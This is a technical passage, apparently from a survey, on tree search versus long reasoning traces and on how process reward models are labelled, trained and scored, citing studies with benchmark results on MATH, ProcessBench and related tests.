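| MCTS | 71.2% | 71% | 57% |

In the first column, beam search and MCTS don't differ significantly from best-of-N, although they generated considerably more tokens. With the same PRM, search helps a lot in the second column and hurts in the third, so a result for one policy is weak evidence of how search will affect another.

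Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a trace but 0.37 ten steps earlier, and search must choose between steps early. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since an early step does not determine the outcome. Still, 79.8% of problems had a correct answer among eight samples, so the PRM also failed to identify some correct finished traces. Increasing the number of candidate steps from 6 to 20, in a search that always followed the highest-scoring one, did not help (71.2% against 71.6%). Greedy best-first search reached only 46.0% accuracy and produced fewer final answers than the other methods.

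Li and colleagues found that when a wrong answer got the highest score on a problem, it was usually one that the policy rarely produced. They suspect that reward models, trained on a narrow range of solutions, misjudge unfamiliar ones. A wide search turns up more unfamiliar solutions, which helps explain why more search can do harm. MCTS worked best with five branches per node and a depth of only three or five steps. As in the 2024 study, scoring did the most harm on easy problems, where both best-of-N and MCTS did worse than a plain majority vote.

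Their remedy, CRISP, adds up the scores of all traces that reach the same answer, so that a rare answer cannot win on one inflated score. It then starts new traces from the opening steps of the best ones. On MATH it reached 76% with Qwen2.5-3B and 67% with Llama-3.1-8B, above every method in the table.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also reports that wider beams never helped current or older reasoning models on AIME or science questions. But its beam search kept the most probable text without using a PRM, so the result is weak evidence against PRM-guided search.

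### When longer traces lower accuracy

Whether a longer trace is better depends on what makes it longer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 to keep reasoning by inserting "Wait". In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, taking a majority vote over several shorter traces beat extending a single trace by up to 22%. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the early gain to more varied output and call it an illusion, which seems too strong because more of the answers were correct.

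In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made several models keep revising their answers to AIME problems. Fewer than 10% of wrong answers became correct. R1-Distill-32B and R1-Distill-14B repeated the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, while QwQ and the smallest R1 model changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones.

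Large models can also become less accurate when they reason for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematical statements, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to around 85–90% with long traces, which kept returning to the irrelevant material. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

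Much of the evidence on length is confounded. Zeng and colleagues found that correct traces are shorter than wrong ones on the same problem, but a model may write more because it has already made a mistake. P(correct | long trace), the accuracy observed among long traces, can then be low even if P(correct | do(long trace)), the accuracy when someone makes the trace longer, is not. Gema and colleagues measured both by ranking five ordinary traces by length and, separately, by asking for more or less reasoning. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest ordinary traces to 30% in its longest, but did not fall this way when they varied the amount of reasoning requested. On logic puzzles, too, the decline was stronger and more consistent across ordinary traces than across requested amounts. Opus 4's losses on the fruit question appeared in both comparisons, so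 the extra reasoning probably caused them.

The same caution applies to Agarwal and colleagues' finding that short traces were more accurate than long ones on easy problems for all eight models tested. On hard problems, the models differed. Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long traces and 22% of its short ones, while R1 was right in 48% of its long traces and 61% of its short ones.

Models can still benefit from reasoning before they answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 20.1% to 41.4%. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct answers from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its rate of hallucinated answers rose from 29.1% to 48.1%, probably because the model declined to answer less often.

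### Why revision gets stuck

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3, R1 distillations and Gemini 2.5 did better with parallel sampling, where each attempt starts afresh, than with sequential sampling, where the model sees its earlier attempts, though in principle seeing them should not hurt. They tested three explanations. Parallel sampling usually ends with a vote or another way of selecting an answer, but adding the same step to sequential sampling did not close the gap. Long inputs did not explain the gap either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy unchanged. The main cause appears to be a lack of exploration. Models that saw earlier solutions reasoned less and wrote solutions much like the last one, sometimes word for word. Gu and colleagues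 compared equal numbers of solutions, though, so the sequential runs also used fewer thinking tokens.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rut an attractor, a set of answers that the process rarely leaves. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs entered one within four rounds. Switching between two models during a run lowered this rate by 21.2 points, because the two models often get stuck on different answers. With switching, coverage was 3.3 points higher than with parallel sampling that used the same computation, so revision can reach answers that fresh attempts miss.

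### Why long traces displaced tree search, and where search still pays

Long self-revising traces nevertheless became the main way to use computation for reasoning, probably mostly because models are trained to produce them. Inserting "Wait" lengthens a trace without making the model more skilled, and *It's Not That Simple* (2025) found that it makes models oscillate between answers. But models that learn to write longer traces during reinforcement learning surpass their earlier peak. RLVR rewards whatever habits of checking and backtracking lead to correct answers, so the policy learns when to search instead of following a fixed procedure. It needs no rule for dividing the trace into steps and no PRM at inference, which removes the scorer that beam search exploits. DeepSeek's report on R1 listed both PRMs and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts.

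Prices matter too. Yang and colleagues charged every model call, including critiques and judging, on 60 competition problems:

| | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| The same, with critique and revision | 80.0% | $0.096 |
| The same, three attempts and a judge | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 95.0% | $0.103 |

Each attempt is a long reasoning trace of up to 131,072 tokens. Three attempts beat one revised trace, but a single trace from Opus, a stronger model, beat both and cost less than the three attempts. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, the three attempts would cost $0.088, slightly less than the Opus trace. Yang and colleagues did not test tree search, and there is little evidence comparing it with long traces at equal cost on the strongest models.

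Search still has advantages when a policy has not learned to reason well by itself. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Li and colleagues' method reached 72.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 1,100 tokens per question. The R1 distillation of the same model reached 64.8% using 3,613 tokens. Search also suits tasks where a program can check partial work exactly, such as formal proof, because a sound checker never accepts an invalid step.

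Tree search may also help with open-ended writing, if the branches really differ. Bamberger and colleagues found that ordinary tree of thoughts gave less varied responses than independent traces, with 2.78 distinct kinds out of eight compared with 3.0. When a controller assigned each branch a different audience and personality, the number rose to 4.94 and quality scores also improved. The trees in this test were only one level deep, so the gain came from better branching, not deeper search.

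All these methods rely on the system being able to abandon a branch without lasting effects, which a software agent cannot do once it has sent an email or deleted a file. On tasks in simulated apps, Yang and colleagues therefore had agents either compare plans before acting or review their progress every two turns and continue from there. The reviews reduced the number of tasks DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed from 78 to 55 out of 160.

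## Where do step labels come from, and what do they measure?

A PRM learns from labelled steps, so what its scores mean depends on how those steps were labelled. People or another language model can judge each step, a program can check it, or researchers can have a policy continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Researchers tend to call all of these labels "correctness", but they measure different things.

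### Human labels

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset Lightman and colleagues released with their study. Annotators marked each step in solutions to MATH problems as positive, neutral or negative. Under the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative.

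In the Game of 24 with 4, 5, 6 and 7, an annotator should mark 5 + 7 = 12 as positive and 4 + 5 = 9 as neutral, because the second step is correct but can't lead to 24. Whoever trains the PRM can then decide whether neutral steps count as good. Counting them as good brings the label close to measuring validity alone, while counting them as bad makes it measure usefulness too. Even when neutral steps count as good, the label also reflects how easy a step is to verify, because a correct step that skips too much work would be marked negative.

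Annotators saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, since that might have biased them towards one method. For about 95% of the labels, they stopped at the first step they marked negative. This kept labeling costs low and made it easier to compare process with outcome supervision. Both give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one, step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

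Many randomly sampled solutions contain obvious errors, which add little to a PRM's training. Lightman and colleagues therefore ranked many solutions per problem with their current best PRM and showed annotators the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. They did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of annotators, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling.

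After filtering, the dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. About 73% of the steps are correct, but only 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer, so annotators rarely saw traces like the baker's, where two wrong steps lead to the right answer. A PRM has to learn about such traces from similar mistakes in traces that failed.

Lightman and colleagues required annotators to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions before they could start, then kept testing them and removed those whose quality slipped. Because 75% was only the minimum for admission, it doesn't support the inference in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. But people do often disagree about steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues,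 2025) notes that 30% of the solutions annotated for ProcessBench had to be discarded because agreement was too low.

### Labels from programs

Kamoi and colleagues avoid both the cost and the disagreement with FoVer, a method in which programs label steps written in formal notation. Suppose a problem states that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. The model has to decide whether C follows, and it writes:

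1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

A solver called Z3 checks each line by testing whether the line's premises and the opposite of its conclusion can all be true at once. If they can, the line is invalid. Line 1 is valid because B cannot be false if A is true and A implies B. Line 2 is invalid because B can be true and C false without contradicting anything the line cites. C does follow from the problem, but only through the premise that B implies C, which the line leaves out. As in the baker trace, the final answer is right but a step is wrong.

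FoVer checks each step on its own, so a sound inference from an earlier false result still counts as correct. The dataset contains 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Half of all the steps come from logic problems. The other half come from formal proofs about school-level word problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks these proofs.

These labels measure strict validity, but only for formal steps, and most traces are in ordinary language. Some of what a PRM learns from them still carries over to ordinary mathematics. There, training on these labels raised the probability that a PRM based on Qwen2.5-7B would score a random correct step above a random incorrect one from 75.9% to 85.8%. The strictness carries over too. In a problem that asked for a whole number, a FoVer-trained PRM gave 0.68 to a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding was harmless. The same model without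 this training gave the step 1.00.

Pisano and Navigli use planning problems such as the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing game Sokoban. A planning program can find a shortest solution from any position, which allows a graded label for every move:

| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Legal, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Legal, but the best continuation returns to an earlier position | 0.5 |
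| Legal, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

At each position, a program labels several random moves, then plays an optimal one and repeats the process. Templates turn the moves into sentences. The method produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems.

A score of 0 means the move is illegal, and the differences among the higher values measure only how useful a legal move is. In the Game of 24, 4 + 5 = 9 would get 0.25, closer to the score of an illegal move than to that of a good one, although the arithmetic is correct. The spacing of the values is a convention, but the categories do not depend on any language model's ability, because if the planner finds that a move makes the goal unreachable, no player could reach it from there.

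Adding these labels to PRM800K raised a 7-billion-parameter PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench from 60.6 to 62.9. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed traces in which the PRM locates the first error and the share of correct traces it accepts. The gain was larger outside mathematics, from 27.6 to 33.5 on average across subjects such as biology and medicine. Pisano and Navigli don't recommend training on planning data alone, because its template sentences don't read like the traces that language models write.

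### Labels from rollouts

Formal checking requires a problem that a program can represent completely. Far more problems come with just a known final answer, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to turn such answers into step labels. They label a step by its chance of success: a model called the completer continues from the step N times, and a program compares the resulting answers with the known one. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

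- soft label = number of successful rollouts / N
- hard label = 1 if at least one rollout succeeds, otherwise 0

Wang, Li and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. If six of the eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, when the true rate is 0.75.

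More rollouts would reduce this error, but they would not turn the label into a measure of validity. The table shows how likely four invented steps are to get a hard label of 1:

| Step | Chance that a rollout succeeds | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, easy to continue | 75% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid, hard to continue | 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| Wrong, often corrected | 30% | 76% | 94% | 100% |
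| Wrong, rarely corrected | 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |

All eight rollouts from the valid step in the second row fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, and the step is then labeled bad in the training data. The wrong step in the third row is almost always labeled good, because the completer tends to correct the mistake. Using 64 rollouts would usually label the valid step good, but it would also label nearly half of the steps in the last row good. Soft labels avoid this problem because they settle near the true success rate. But a 5% success rate doesn't distinguish a sound but difficult step from a wrong one that is occasionally repaired.

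Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared these labels with ones estimated from the rollouts of a 70-billion-parameter completer. With four rollouts, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Adding more rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, which the researchers attribute to false positives, but brought the soft labels closer to the human ones. Accuracy would probably be below 86% on more difficult problems, because a strong completer can finish most school arithmetic from any sound step.

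Larger completers produced better labels, and a completer that had not seen the test questions in training produced much worse ones.

### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

With eight rollouts per step, a 20-step trace requires 160 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the cost with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error and finds it by repeated halving. Take a trace of eight steps that ends in a wrong answer:

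1. Some rollouts from the end of step 4 succeed, so the search treats steps 1–4 as correct and looks among steps 5–8.
2. Some rollouts from the end of step 6 succeed, which leaves steps 7 and 8.
3. No rollout from the end of step 7 succeeds, so step 7 is the first error.

The search has checked three positions instead of eight. With M steps and k rollouts per check, the total number of rollouts grows in proportion to k log M rather than kM.

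OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones for errors. It favours wrong-answer rollouts that start from points where most other rollouts reach the right answer, because the policy could have avoided their mistakes. The idea comes from PRM800K's use of convincing wrong-answer solutions. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from rolling out every step. They trained on a random sample of 1.5 million.

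Halving works if rollouts sometimes succeed before the first error and never succeed after it. When this assumption fails, the search can be wrong by several steps. For example, if the first error is in step 3 but the policy still recovers from it in 30% of rollouts from step 4, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 94% of the time, and the search will place the error in steps 5–8. If the error is instead in step 7, but the problem is so hard that only 5% of rollouts from step 4 succeed, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the search will place the error in the first four steps, which are all sound. To reduce such noise, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too easy or too hard for their policy. This probably helps, but it also leaves the PRM without labels for the hardest problems.

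### Labels from model judges

A language model can also judge whether each step is valid. This requires no rollouts and assesses validity directly, but the model's mistakes end up in the labels.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried to improve such labels without using known answers. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times, and they labelled each step by majority vote. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on labels from single checks and 66.4 for one whose judge had seen the correct final answer.

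Rahman and colleagues explain that a judge who knows the answer anchors on it, passing flawed steps when the final answer is right and failing sound steps when it is wrong. A judge who knows that the baker fills 3 bags might read the three lines less carefully. But the known answer still raised the score by 2.5 points over single checks without it, so it seems to have helped more than it hurt. The vote also used 16 checks per solution, so a fairer test would take a vote among 16 checks that all had the answer.

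They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's verdicts. Single checks by the judge matched their labels on 76% of steps, and a vote among 16 checks matched on 89%. If the judge were right 76% of the time on every step and its errors were independent, the vote would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same steps, although some of the human labels may be wrong.

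People could label the doubtful steps instead. Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, which asks human annotators to label steps only when the automatic signals are uncertain. This saves labour, but it would miss errors that a judge makes consistently and with confidence.

Voting also helped with a weaker judge. It raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1 when the judge had 14 billion parameters, the same size as the PRM, so the PRM was not just copying a stronger model.

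### Predicting success and finding errors

If rollout labels and validity labels measure different things, PRMs trained on them should be good at different tasks. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested this with four sets of labels. In the table, best-of-8 is the accuracy of the answers each PRM selected, and the other columns give F1 scores on ProcessBench. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems.

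| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | F1, average | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Among the last three rows, PRMs that were better at finding errors were worse at selecting answers. The differences in best-of-8 are small, and majority voting got 66.2%, more than any of the four. Still, the two columns help explain why Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both reported that their rollout labels beat PRM800K. Both studies used their PRMs to choose among traces and counted correct final answers. This tests how well a PRM predicts success, which is what rollout labels estimate.

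The comparison with PRM800K is confounded because its solutions come from a different model and cover only MATH problems. The two middle rows have the same problems and solutions but different labels. Switching from rollout labels to judge labels raised the average F1 by 6.4 points and lowered best-of-8 by 0.6.

With the Qwen data, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted 91.2% of the correct traces on GSM8K but only 54.4% on Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems. The PRM trained on judge labels accepted 95.4% on Omni-MATH. One would expect this if rollouts gave bad labels to many valid steps on hard problems because the policy couldn't finish from there.

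Traces that contain a wrong step but still reach the correct answer provide a more direct test. On such traces in ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error 3.8% of the time, and one trained on PRM800K located it 38.2% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping only solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the first error, which they call consensus filtering. Only about 40% of the solutions survived, but a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which also used consensus filtering, reached an F1 of 73.5 and located 53.9% of the errors in solutions with correct answers. The filter probably removes many mistakes that only one method makes. It must also remove many solutions where the policy cannot reach the right answer from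 a valid step or can recover from a wrong one, so the PRM is trained on few examples of either.

Exact labels from another domain also helped. When Pisano and Navigli added their planning problems to the Math-Shepherd data, average F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.0, partly because the PRM became stricter. On Omni-MATH, the share of first errors it located rose from 4.0% to 13.6%, but the share of correct traces it accepted fell from 96.7% to 79.7%.

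The studies disagree about whether to train on soft or hard labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy on individual steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before consensus filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels after it. One explanation for the last result is that once a judge has confirmed a step as valid, a soft label of 0.25 reflects only how difficult the policy finds the rest of the problem, which is noise for a PRM that is supposed to judge validity. Zhang and colleagues also found that requiring more than one successful rollout for a good label made their PRMs worse, perhaps because it labels even more valid steps on hard problems as bad.

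A rollout label estimates how often a particular policy will reach the right answer from a given step, while a human or formal label estimates whether the step is valid. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts future success a value model and reserve the name PRM for one that judges the current step. The chance of success is useful for deciding which partial trace to extend in a search, but a student who wants to know which line is wrong needs to know whether each step is valid. Rollout labels also go out of date when the policy changes. If a better policy succeeds 90% of the time from a step where the old one succeeded 5% of the time, the label should change, although the step is as valid as before.

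## How is a process reward model trained, and how do its scores become one verdict?

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Researchers then train it on step labels, either to output a score for each step or to write a critique before its verdict. They can also skip step labels and derive the scores from a model that has learned only from final answers. To rank whole traces, they also need a rule for combining each trace's step scores into one, and the choice of rule can change which trace ranks first.

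### A number for each step

A discriminative PRM reads the problem and the trace up to step t and outputs a score rₜ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is good. If the label cₜ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a single step is

−[cₜ log rₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The score can come from a small extra layer on top of the network or from the probabilities of two tokens such as "+" and "−". One pass through the network scores every step, so this design takes little compute to run.

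When labels stop at the first error, the total cost has a simple meaning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) writes the probability that step j is the first wrong one as

r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

The negative logarithm of the probability that step j is the first error equals the sum of the cross-entropy losses up to step j. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the third step is the first error with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Likewise, the product of all the scores is the probability that the trace contains no error.

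### A critique before the verdict

A generative PRM writes its judgment as text, so unlike a discriminative PRM, it can spend more computation on steps that are harder to check. In the simplest version, it writes only "Yes" or "No" after each step, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Rahman and colleagues trained one PRM that writes only verdicts and another that writes a rationale before each verdict.

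Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, add a program. For each step, the PRM writes a critique vₜ that includes code, a computer runs the code, and the output fₜ goes back into the context before the verdict:

rₜ = P("Yes" | problem, steps so far, earlier critiques and outputs, vₜ, fₜ)

For the baker's first line, the code would multiply 4 by 12 and print 48, which contradicts the 42 in the trace. Critiques vary between samples, so one can draw several and average their scores. If three critiques give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the step fails at a threshold of 0.5. With this averaging, the 7-billion-parameter version, trained on only 23,000 examples, beat a 72-billion-parameter discriminative PRM on ProcessBench.

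Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, needed even fewer labels. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These critiques cover about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, the resulting PRM, ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a discriminative PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8 points on 86 physics questions and by 4.5 on 200 programming problems.

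The human labels played a smaller role here than in a discriminative PRM because they only filtered critiques that another model could already write. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about the ability of reasoning models to check steps than about the value of a label. Part of the gain also came from training the models to produce usable output. Before training, the base models often looped, ran out of tokens or solved the problem themselves instead of judging the solution, and changing a few words of the instruction could change F1 by 3 to 4 points.

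Critiques have drawbacks. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution, and its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank traces that all look good. Khalifa and colleagues also found that after ThinkPRM labels one step incorrect, it is more likely to reject later steps.

### Step scores from an outcome model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an outcome model in such a way that step scores come with it. They take two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as the reference and train the other. The reward for a whole trace y is the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give it:

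R(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in the paper's experiments. Training raises R for traces with correct answers and lowers it for the others. One version converts R to a probability and applies cross-entropy loss, with the correctness of the final answer as the label.

The probability of a trace is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum, and one can compute it for an unfinished trace too. If qₜ is its value after t steps, the reward for step t is the change:

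qₜ − qₜ₋₁ = β log [π(yₜ | earlier steps) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier steps)]

If the trained model finds a step twice as probable as the reference does, the step earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If it finds the step half as probable, the step loses the same amount. Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit PRM. (The survey by Zheng and colleagues uses the term more broadly, for PRMs that do without annotated steps.)

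Yuan and colleagues prove that

qₜ = β log E[exp(R(y) / β)]

where the average E runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish the trace. This value lies between the average and the maximum of R over those endings, and so between what soft and hard rollout labels estimate. However, the equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the probabilities that π gives to all possible endings add up to 1. It guarantees that the step rewards agree with the model's own outcome reward. It doesn't guarantee that the outcome reward is accurate or that a highly rewarded step is valid.

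The method selects answers well in practice, though more than half of its improvement over a single trace required no reward training. Yuan and colleagues had their PRMs choose among 4, 16 or 64 traces from three policies on MATH-500. A single trace was right 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing with the untrained reference model, which scored steps by their probability alone, raised this to 45.8%. The best of their PRMs, which learned from pairs of correct and incorrect traces, averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd's method on the same data. The cross-entropy version reached 48.4% and needed about 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd for data collection and training.

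### Linking the steps to the outcome

Ordinary cross-entropy puts no constraint on how the scores within one trace relate. A PRM could give 0.1 to a step and 0.9 to the next, although the next one builds on it. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), conditional reward modelling fixes the relation in advance. For each step, the model predicts h(t), the probability that the trace goes wrong at step t if it has not gone wrong before. The probability of still being on course after t steps is then

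S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), the amount by which that step changes log S. Because the step rewards add up to log S(T), where T is the last step, every step has a definite share in the predicted outcome.

The training loss has three terms. For a trace with a correct answer, one term raises S(T). For a trace with a wrong answer, the other two lower S(T) and raise the probability that the first error is at the labelled step. If we write rₜ for 1 − h(t), the terms that raise S(T) and locate the first error become the ordinary cross-entropy, stopped at the first error. Only the term that lowers S(T) is new, so the method is closer to an ordinary PRM than it looks from its formulas.

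It still did better than an ordinary PRM trained on the same data in most comparisons. In beam search on MATH-500 with 100 samples, it reached 63.0%, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary PRM. In best-of-128, it reached 56.6% compared with 54.6% with one policy, and 50.6% compared with 47.6% with the other. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, it was slightly behind with one of the two policies (68.5% compared with 68.9%).

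Zhang, Shan and colleagues define a trace as having gone wrong once it can no longer reach the correct answer. By this definition, the baker's trace never goes wrong. A trace that does go wrong can never recover, so S(t) can only fall.

Recovery is what Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their PRM predicts two probabilities for each step: αₜ, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and ρₜ, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

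pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)ρₜ

starting from p₀ = 1. Suppose a model writes that 4 trays of 12 rolls make 42 rolls, and α₁ is 0.9. Then p₁ is 0.1. The next line reads, "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48," with α₂ = 0.05 and ρ₂ = 0.9, so p₂ = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.91. With ρ fixed at zero, the formula becomes that of conditional reward modelling, and the score could not rise above 0.1 again.

The final value p_T can be trained on whether the answer is correct. Because p_T depends on every earlier α and ρ, this also trains the predictions for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many traces with only outcome labels. The model probably has to learn about repairs mostly from the outcome labels, because PRM800K's annotators usually stopped at the first error.

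In beam search, the method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 5.6 points on average, but it was built on a newer base model. It beat a PRM with the same base model and both kinds of labels, but no propagation, by 3.0 points. Setting ρ to zero lowered the score by 3.3 points, and preventing the outcome labels from training earlier steps lowered it by 6.7. In best-of-N, the method beat the Qwen model by only 0.3 points. It was worse than the Qwen model at locating errors, with an F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench compared with 73.5.

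### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPS, a method for training a generative PRM without step labels. The model reads a trace, writes a critique, labels every step and gives a verdict on the outcome. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. During training, the model generates several critiques of the same trace, and each update makes all the text of the better-rewarded ones more probable, including their step labels. If careful checking leads to better verdicts, it should become more common.

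On ProcessBench, this worked very well. The table gives average F1 scores as Fan and colleagues report them:

| Model | Training signal | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | Critiques filtered by human labels | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | Critiques filtered by rollout labels | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollout and judge labels | 78.3 |
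| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

The trained model also beat GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude 4.7 Opus (79.3), which were only prompted, but not o1-mini (87.9). Training raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 13.9 points when the model wrote a critique, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output labels without one.

Fan and colleagues support the idea with a bound on I, the information that a critique carries about which steps are valid, beyond what the model could tell before writing it:

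I ≥ H(outcome before the critique) − H_b(error rate) − H(outcome given the step labels)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verdict's error rate. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to guess at first, the verdicts are usually right and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. But an outcome that is either right or wrong has at most one bit of uncertainty, so a critique that reveals only that some step is wrong can satisfy the bound. Locating the first error in a ten-step trace can require more than three bits of information. The bound therefore doesn't explain why TIPS is good at finding errors, and the evidence for TIPS has to come from the experiments.

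In one of these, the training failed. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome verdicts kept improving while F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell, which suggests the model had learned to predict outcomes without careful checking. On software-agent tasks, where a run can fail without any single step being clearly wrong, accuracy in finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

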